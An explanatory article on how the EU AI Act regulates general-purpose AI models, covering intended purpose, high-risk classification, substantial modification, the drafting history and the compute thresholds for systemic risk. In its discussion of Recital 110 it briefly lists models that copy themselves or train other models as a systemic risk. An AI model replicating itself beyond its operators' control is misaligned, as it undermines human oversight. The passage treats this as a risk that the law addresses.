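# How the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models that have no intended purpose

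## How the AI Act regulates AI by intended purpose

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act consists of two sets of rules. The first covers AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use, and sorts them by the risk their use poses. The second covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models inside chatbots, and depends on what a model can do.

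According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the European Commission proposed a risk-based law for AI systems in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer states what a product is for, and that use determines which requirements the product must meet. The manufacturer, sometimes with an outside inspector, checks that the product meets them before selling it. The AI Act calls the stated use the "intended purpose".

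### The documents and the dates

The Act is binding. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, which explain which models and companies it thinks the new chapter covers. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), drafted by independent experts, was published the same month. Companies may sign it to show that they meet their duties, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. The Code consists of numbered commitments, each divided into measures. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) goes through Measures 8.1 to 8.3 one by one.

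The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
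| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement, including fines on those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

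The last two dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, a late addition to the Act, since August 2026, but because of the postponement the high-risk duties at the centre of the 2021 proposal are still a year or more away.

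### Models, systems and providers

According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, an AI model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model that produces its answers is a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and developers can build it into many different systems.

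Most duties fall on the provider. *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Placing on the market, or release for short, means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company that builds a model into its own AI system is a downstream provider, whether it made the model or licensed it. An employer or hospital that uses a system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

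Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for an AI system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this use in its instructions for use, sales and promotional material, public statements, and technical documentation. Because the definition mentions only AI systems, a general-purpose model has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, even if its developer has particular customers in mind.

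Since the provider writes these materials, it has considerable control over how the law treats its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit that control. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those same uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A general chatbot could therefore count as high-risk because of how its provider advertises it. The guidelines were still a consultation draft in May 2026, and even the final version would not be binding, so the question remains open until a court decides it.

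### How the stated use sets the risk class

The Act sorts AI systems into several tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are the next tier and carry the heaviest duties. The tier below includes systems such as chatbots, whose providers must mainly tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places no requirements on the remaining systems. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

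Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases, and the intended purpose matters in both. The first is when the provider intends the system as a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or the system is itself such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The second is when the system's intended use appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, law enforcement and employment.

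Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined competency profile, and describes it that way in the manual and sales brochure. That description is the intended purpose. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, including filtering applications, so the system is high-risk.

A ranking tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision, according to the European Commission's *Employment* page, which collects examples for this part of Annex III. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald likewise warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that a "human in the loop" does not change the classification by itself. Human involvement can, however, help show that a tool does only narrow or preparatory work, which is one of the grounds for exemption under Article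 6(3).

The exemptions show how much classification depends on use. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the recruitment category, since the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice. Neither is high-risk, but a tool that ranks applicants is, even though all three could run on the same language model.

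### What the provider tests

The provider of a high-risk system must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 9, the provider runs a risk-management process throughout the system's life. It identifies the system's known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. It then estimates how serious those risks are, under both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and takes measures against them. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose.

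For the CV-ranking system, the vendor would check how well the rankings match the competency profile and whether the system gives lower scores to equally qualified women or candidates with disabilities, the harm the Commission highlights in its examples. The training and testing data would have to represent the people who apply for such jobs. Good results on applications for engineering posts would be little evidence that the system ranks applicants for shop assistant jobs well.

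Misuse under Article 3(13) covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, even if nobody has bad intentions. A hurried recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without opening the applications, although the manual calls for a review of each one. A store manager might try the tool on applicants for a managerial job. The vendor has to consider both, but it does not have to find out whether the language model inside the product could help someone write malware, because no one would foreseeably use a CV-ranking tool for that. This limit keeps the assessment manageable, but it also means that assessing one system may reveal very little about the model inside it.

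The vendor then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for most Annex III uses, including recruitment. The vendor checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation without an outside inspector, though biometric systems can need one. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The same company therefore writes the intended purpose, designs the tests and judges the results. National authorities can investigate after the system is released, but they do not approve it beforehand.

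### Which changes reopen the assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when the provider assessed it. The Act addresses later changes through the concept of "substantial modification", which *Recital 128* traces to existing product law. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if nobody resells the modified system and the current user keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

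CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this test to a CV-screening system like the one above. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series. In the example, a retailer buys the system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs, and its HR department later starts using it to assess existing employees for promotion. The department adds performance reviews and attendance records, a kind of data the vendor never used to train or validate the system, and a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The purpose has moved from hiring to promotion, which is a separate entry in Annex III, and the new data and video feature may change the system's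 performance and risks. Under Article 25(1), a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the retailer would be responsible for the new assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. CERRE describes four:

- The retailer keeps the system as it is but uses it for every job it advertises, including senior ones.
- It retrains the system periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, and the results shift slightly between demographic groups.
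- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the accuracy of the predictions changes significantly.

CERRE does not give a firm answer for any of the four cases. Much depends on what the vendor wrote into the initial assessment. A vendor that declared there that it would retrain the system every year, and assessed the effects, has a good argument that the retraining is not a substantial modification. A vendor that described the product narrowly may have to repeat the assessment after a routine update. CERRE therefore sees a strategic choice for vendors between a broad assessment at the outset and a greater risk of repeating it later. If the vendor's materials limit the system to entry-level roles, the retailer's use of it for senior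 jobs looks to me like the clearest of the four cases, because the stated context of use is part of the intended purpose.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system released before the high-risk duties take effect must meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. A CV-ranking system released in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years if its vendor made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

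All of these tests compare a changed system with an earlier assessment of that system for a stated use. General-purpose AI systems such as chat assistants usually have no such assessment, and CERRE concludes that the substantial-modification rules do not apply to them in the same way. The rules are even harder to apply to the underlying models, because Article 3 defines "intended purpose" and "substantial modification" only for AI systems.

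## Why lawmakers wrote separate rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers first tried to exempt these models, then tried to treat them like high-risk systems. In December 2023, they agreed on a separate chapter for them. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that other companies could already build into their products in 2021, is a convenient test case for each version.

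### Regulating by use alone

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief published two months after the proposal, described it as a plan to regulate high-risk "use cases". OpenAI would probably have had no high-risk duties for GPT-3, because it offered the model as a general text tool and not for any use on the Commission's high-risk list. A vendor that built a CV-ranking product on GPT-3 would have had to meet all the high-risk duties. Under a recital, suppliers of pre-trained models were expected to cooperate with such vendors "as appropriate", but the proposal did not define what they had to hand over.

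Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, made this division explicit. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), said that general-purpose AI systems have no intended purpose. It gave speech recognition, translation and question answering as examples. Under a new Article 52a, releasing such a system would not by itself bring it under the regulation, whether or not it was open source. Anyone who then used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had such a purpose, would become the provider.

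OpenAI would have had no duties for GPT-3 apart from the same vague request to cooperate. Companies and institutions further down the supply chain would have taken on duties they had little means of fulfilling. A school that used GPT-3 to grade entrance exams, for example, would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen.

### Treating possible uses as intended ones

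France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. In May, the European digital-policy think tank Open Future reported in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) that the new draft deleted Article 52a. The draft instead covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties for high-risk systems.

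The draft from the Council of the EU (2022) predates ChatGPT by half a year, although commentators often trace the general-purpose rules to ChatGPT. The draft still followed the older approach, defining general-purpose systems as those "intended by the provider" to perform generally applicable functions. The final Act instead defines general-purpose models by what they can do.

The Czech presidency finished the Council's position in late 2022. The member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. Article 4b of the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. Providers would check their own compliance, keep technical documentation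 for ten years and give downstream companies the information they needed.

The Council left it to the Commission to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems later, through implementing acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission would adopt these acts within 18 months of the law's entry into force, and member states would keep the final say over them. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that a question with such consequences for companies belonged in the law itself.

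Two provisions determined what the Council's position would have meant for GPT-3. Article 4b(6) required providers to read every reference to "intended purpose" as meaning *possible* high-risk use. Article 4c lifted all the duties in Article 4b if the provider excluded every high-risk use in its instructions.

Without an exclusion, OpenAI would have had to meet the high-risk requirements for an enormous range of uses. A language model can rank job applicants, grade exams, assess creditworthiness and summarise asylum applications, and each use requires different data and tests. OpenAI could not have tested its model against a defined job profile, as the vendor of a CV-ranking tool can, because it did not know which jobs, applicants or country its customers had in mind. Nearly every capable language model would also have counted as high-risk, so the category would no longer have distinguished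 dangerous products from harmless ones.

A one-sentence exclusion in the terms of service would have removed all of these duties without changing what the model could do or what data OpenAI had trained it on.

The Council tried to close this loophole by requiring good faith. The exclusion would not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", and a provider that learned of misuse had to act against it. But a company that sells a language model to thousands of customers always has some reason to expect that one of them will ignore the terms. A strict reading of the condition would therefore have made the exclusion useless to any successful provider, while a lenient one would have exempted almost all of them. The model itself had very little effect on the outcome, which depended on how suspicious a regulator expected the provider to be.

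The approach also missed some serious harms. Helping a criminal write malware is not on the high-risk list, so a provider could have tested GPT-3 thoroughly for every listed use without testing whether it would help write malware.

### From uses to models

The European Parliament (2024) sought to regulate the model itself through amendments that introduced duties for "foundation models". It adopted them on 14 June 2023, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal the following January. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition: an AI model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

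The Commission had written that the risks of AI depend on "its specific application and use". Parliament added "the level of technological development", a small edit that shows the change in thinking. Recital 5 of the final Act keeps the idea.

Under Parliament's version, OpenAI would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias, and meet requirements for performance, safety and cybersecurity. It would also have had to register the model in an EU database and give downstream companies the documentation they needed. As long as it offered the model through an API, which lets customers send requests without receiving the model itself, it would normally have had to keep cooperating with those companies. These duties applied whatever customers did with the model. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative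 AI* (2023) notes that they fell only on foundation model providers. Users of those models could still have duties under the rules for high-risk systems.

Parliament stated that none of this made foundation models high-risk, which avoided the Council's problem of having to imagine every possible use. One weakness of Parliament's version was that it set no threshold of size or capability, so a start-up with a modest model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI. Another was that it asked providers to show that their models were predictable and interpretable before there was an agreed way to measure either. Parliament acknowledged in a recital that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed.

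In November 2023, as negotiations between Parliament and the Council neared their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, were two of the few European companies developing large language models. The three governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities and limits. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

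Under this approach, OpenAI would have had to publish information about its models, much as it already did, with no penalty for doing it badly. The paper's central argument was the same as the reasoning behind the 2021 proposal, that all the risk lies in the application. This reasoning has a gap, because it puts all the duties on the company that builds the application, including duties that only the model's developer can carry out.

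The Spanish presidency looked for a compromise in its note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It observed that the Council and Parliament had targeted different parts of the value chain but seemed to have the same concerns. It proposed "only very limited obligations" for all general-purpose models, with codes of practice to help providers meet them, and further duties for models that posed systemic risks. The emphasis on limited duties and codes probably reflects the joint paper, although the note mentions only recent feedback from delegations.

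Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December. The final Act keeps the two levels and much of the wording of the Spanish draft, but four differences matter:

- The Spanish draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Act lowered this threshold tenfold, to 10^25.
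- The draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it in line with the state of the art. The Act requires this only for systemic-risk models.
- The draft kept part of the Council's 2022 approach for general-purpose *systems* that a deployer could use directly in a high-risk setting. Their providers would have had to list the possible high-risk uses and meet adapted requirements. The Act has no such duty.
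- The draft definition of a model with systemic risk explained that its outputs "may not be known and understood" at the time of release. The Act dropped that explanation.

The Act provides for codes, as France, Germany and Italy wanted, but uses them as a way for companies to show that they comply with binding rules. A company that rejects the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so, and the Commission can fine it if it fails to do so.

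### The reasons for regulating the model itself

The Act's recitals contain three reasons for this choice, and they support different duties.

The simplest explanation is that a general-purpose model has no single use to classify. Recital 97 stresses the generality of these models, and recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example. Under recital 100, even a finished system built on such a model may serve a variety of purposes. This explains why the high-risk test does not work for models, but not what should replace it. The Slovenian presidency, for example, started from the same premise in 2021 and concluded that the Act should impose no duties for general-purpose systems.

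Another reason, according to recital 101, is that downstream companies need a good understanding of a model to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties. Parliament had already cited these companies' "lack of control" over the model's development, and the resulting imbalance of power, in 2023.

Suppose the CV-ranking vendor finds that its product gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names. If it uses the underlying model through an API, it can rewrite its instructions to the model, filter the output or switch to another supplier, but it cannot examine the training data to find the cause or retrain the original model. Only the model's provider can do that, and correcting the model would help every other customer too.

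Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, generalises this into a principle of control, under which actors with more control over an AI system's design or operation should have more responsibility for preventing harm. Product law already treats manufacturers this way. Deployers control who uses a system and for which tasks, so they should answer for those choices.

The argument from control is strong for models behind an API and somewhat weaker for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A downstream company can study and retrain an open model, although it may still know little about the original data. The argument supports the view that providers should share information with their customers, and perhaps fix known defects, but it does not by itself justify testing a model for its ability to help with biological weapons.

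The third reason, which explains that duty, is that some harms result from a model's capabilities and reach, regardless of what its customers intend. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Its examples include lower barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

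A law based on intended purpose does not easily cover such risks. No provider would declare that its product is intended for building chemical weapons, and a person who misuses a chatbot that way would not file a conformity assessment. The Act's rule on foreseeable misuse does not fill this gap, because it applies to high-risk systems and a general chatbot may not be one.

Teichmann adds that developers can foresee these generic dangers, such as disinformation or help with malware, even when they know nothing about a particular customer. The dangers are greater when a model is widely used. If a hundred companies build products on one model and its safeguards have a flaw, all hundred products may have that flaw, while each company sees only its own product.

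Teichmann also defends the Act's lighter duties for open models, arguing that a developer who publishes the weights gives up control over later use. This is reasonable for documentation and customer support, but the same loss of control makes it more important to test for dangerous capabilities before release. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas a developer that runs its model behind an API can still block a user or add a filter.

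The third reason is therefore the main justification for the strictest duties. It holds only if models have these capabilities and providers can detect them, which is why much of the rest of the regime depends on how good the evaluations are.

### Objections to the separate chapter

Business groups objected first. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, said in a statement on the Council's planned position that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It feared that Europe would lose access to systems that use such AI in high-risk areas, and it asked for a full impact assessment.

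This was a good objection to the Council's 2022 version, which would have given a provider heavy duties because of a possible use, even if nobody ever chose it. The objection applies less to the final Act, since most general-purpose models have only documentation, transparency and copyright duties, and the heavier duties depend on signs of greater danger. The request for an impact assessment remains more relevant, because the Commission's assessment dated from 2021 and could not have covered a chapter that negotiators agreed in December 2023.

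Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a more detailed version of the argument in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). Carey points out that the Act sorts AI systems into several tiers but gives general-purpose models a simple yes-or-no test for systemic risk. In Carey's view, this abandons proportionality, the core of risk-based regulation. The criticism is fair about entry into the systemic-risk class, because a model just over the line has the same statutory duties as the most capable model. It is less convincing about the duties themselves. Under Article 56, codes of practice should set measures proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability, so a provider of a less dangerous systemic-risk model can justify doing less.

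France, Germany and Italy wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, a distinction EU law has never drawn so strictly. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and must supply more safety data at higher volumes. Chemicals, like models, have many uses, and the manufacturer often knows more about their hazards than the buyer.

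The AI rules are weaker than the chemical rules in how they identify danger. Toxicologists have established tests for many chemical hazards, while the Act relies partly on a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Carey raises two cases against this threshold. In the first, a smaller model becomes dangerous because someone builds it into critical infrastructure. This is a weak example, because a safety component for critical infrastructure is already a high-risk use under Annex III. In the second, a model needs less computation in training because it uses more when answering questions. This is a real problem, since such a model could be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate the model individually or change the threshold, but only after it notices the problem.

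Carey's main claim is that the Act turns uncertainty into a legal category, "systemic risk". Lawmakers did not know what harm advanced models might cause, and creating the category did not reduce that uncertainty. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. Lawmakers wanted small fish to escape so that stocks would recover, and the science of the time supported this. Experts later questioned catching the larger fish because it removed the genes that produce large fish. Rules based on a scientific assumption may stay in force after experts no longer accept it.

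The problem is greater for AI because the law's standard changes over time. The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without setting a fixed level of danger. As newer models become more capable, an older model may stop meeting the definition even though it can still do everything it could before. Carey adds that these tests are based on the performance of earlier models, although lawmakers wanted to prevent future harm.

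The drafting history partly supports Carey. The Spanish presidency's draft explicitly treated unknown outputs as a reason a model might pose systemic risks. The final text is narrower. Article 3(65) refers to a model's reach or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so not knowing what a model might output is not enough on its own to establish systemic risk. Even so, in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". He said this more than two years after the political agreement and four months before the Commission could start issuing fines.

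This is a serious burden on companies, but it does not show that lawmakers should have chosen one of the earlier versions. The 2021 proposal was clearer for OpenAI only because it left the uncertainty to schools and small software vendors, who knew less about the model. Carey also opposes leaving general-purpose AI unregulated, and accepts that detailed rules would adapt badly to surprises. The developer is better placed than its customers to investigate an unfamiliar risk.

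This does not mean that the developer should also decide which risks count. Carey objects that the Act leaves much of the definition of systemic risk to a code of practice that companies helped to shape, and expects them to favour risks they can measure over harder questions about fundamental rights. The concern is legitimate, but the rules for high-risk systems have a similar weakness because they rely on technical standards from private bodies in which industry takes part. The Commission can limit companies' influence through its power to judge whether a code is adequate, but only if it has enough expertise of its own to disagree with them.

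Carey's last objection is that the duties on systemic risk apply only to the model's provider, although a model causes harm only through the systems built on it. A chat assistant built on a systemic-risk model may itself count as low-risk and have few duties beyond transparency. The gap is narrower than Carey suggests, because Article 55 requires the model's provider to assess risks that may stem from the model's use, including in other companies' products.

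But a provider can assess only the risks it can foresee. A downstream company that connects the model to its payment system and lets the model act without human approval may create a danger the provider never tested for. Unless the product is high-risk, the Act does not require the downstream company to test for that danger either. Carey considers extending the duties to such companies, but notes that small firms would then have to carry out assessments that even the largest developers find difficult.

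## Which models are covered and which are treated as posing systemic risk

The Act first tests whether a model is general-purpose, and then whether it poses systemic risk. A model that is not general-purpose falls outside the chapter, however dangerous it is. A general-purpose model that also poses systemic risk is subject to the extra duties in Article 55. In practice, both tests rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

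### Whether a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into a variety of systems, regardless of how the provider distributes it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, but recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters (the values it learns in training), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general.

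The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a test that a small company can apply. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text (including code), speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability a general-purpose model should have, and chose compute because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data. It singled out language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason.

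Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models it had used as references were unrepresentative, since academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, of at least 201 models that the higher threshold still covers.

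The test is only indicative, and whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can actually perform. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because that task is too narrow. The same is true of a music generator that sings lyrics, although it technically produces language. A chess program is also excluded because it is narrow and does not produce language. An unusually versatile model can still be general-purpose even if its training compute is below the test's threshold.

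### Estimating training compute

For large language models of the standard "dense" type, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working backwards through the model to adjust it takes about four more.

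Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, the figures Meta published for its largest Llama 3.1 model, takes about 3.8 × 10^25. Only the second model exceeds the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Likely position |
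|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Model A" in the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the general-purpose line |
| "Model C" in the guidelines | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| First example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Second example above | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |

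The first two rows show that the guidelines fit recital 98 only loosely. Model A falls below the threshold with almost four billion parameters, while Model C exceeds it with fewer than a billion because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would pass 10^25 operations in just over three weeks at the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the guidelines assume for them.

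For the general-purpose threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generated 100 synthetic training examples and kept the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible. It can leave out compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It can also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one, known as distillation.

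The estimate of training compute may be off by up to 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Near the threshold, classification therefore depends partly on how the provider calculated its estimate. The provider must document its method and assumptions.

### The two routes to systemic risk

*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk in either of two cases. The first is when the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. According to *Recital 111*, compute was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act entered into force, and the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks.

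In the second case, the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, listed in *Annex XIII* (copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), include the model's size, data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. Reach is also a criterion, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still decide whether to designate a model that meets this threshold.

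A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations would most visibly enter the class by designation, but it can also legally enter by the first route. If it matches the most advanced models, it has high-impact capabilities, however much compute its training used. The European Commission accepts that duties apply from the moment a model meets this condition, but it ties the duty to notify to the compute thresholds, at least until it adopts further indicators. The provider of a very efficient frontier model could therefore have all the duties of Article 55 but, on the Commission's reading, no obligation to report that the model exists.

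### Notice, rebuttal and reassessment

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know in advance. A company that plans to train a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, for example, has to reserve the chips beforehand, so it knows the approximate compute before training begins. The Commission expects the company to estimate the compute before the main training run and to notify at that point. The notice gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the compute threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case the model crosses the threshold later.

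With the notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts. The model is compared with the leading models at the time of notification, so the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a better case when competitors have used a hundred times as many. Safeguards do not strengthen the case. If a model could assist with a cyberattack but its provider has trained it to refuse, the European Commission would treat the refusals as a way of managing the risk, and the model would stay in the systemic-risk class.

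The extra duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is treated as having posed systemic risk since it met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it.

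For a model that the Commission designates under Annex XIII, the duties begin when the provider learns of the designation. But if a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties date from when the model met the condition, and it risks a fine.

The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose after the decision. The provider of a model classified through the compute presumption may present arguments "with its notification", but Article 52 has no matching procedure for requesting a reassessment later. This omission is odd because an older model can fall behind the most advanced ones.

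The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

Providers often fine-tune, compress or merge versions of a model and release updates under new names. The European Commission treats all of these versions as one model. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a large body of data, and includes everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release. A provider's own update can require a renewed evaluation, but it does not create a new model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants of a covered model stay covered.

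This broad view affects the compute count. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to train it to solve harder problems. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission. The provider might object that recital 111 mentions only methods for improving a model "prior to deployment". The wording gives this objection some support, but accepting it would produce a strange result, since the improved model is just as capable whether the extra training came before or after release.

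It also affects deadlines, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline to the entire lifecycle of models released before 2 August 2025. A provider that keeps building on an older pre-training run could release improved versions for two years under the later deadline.

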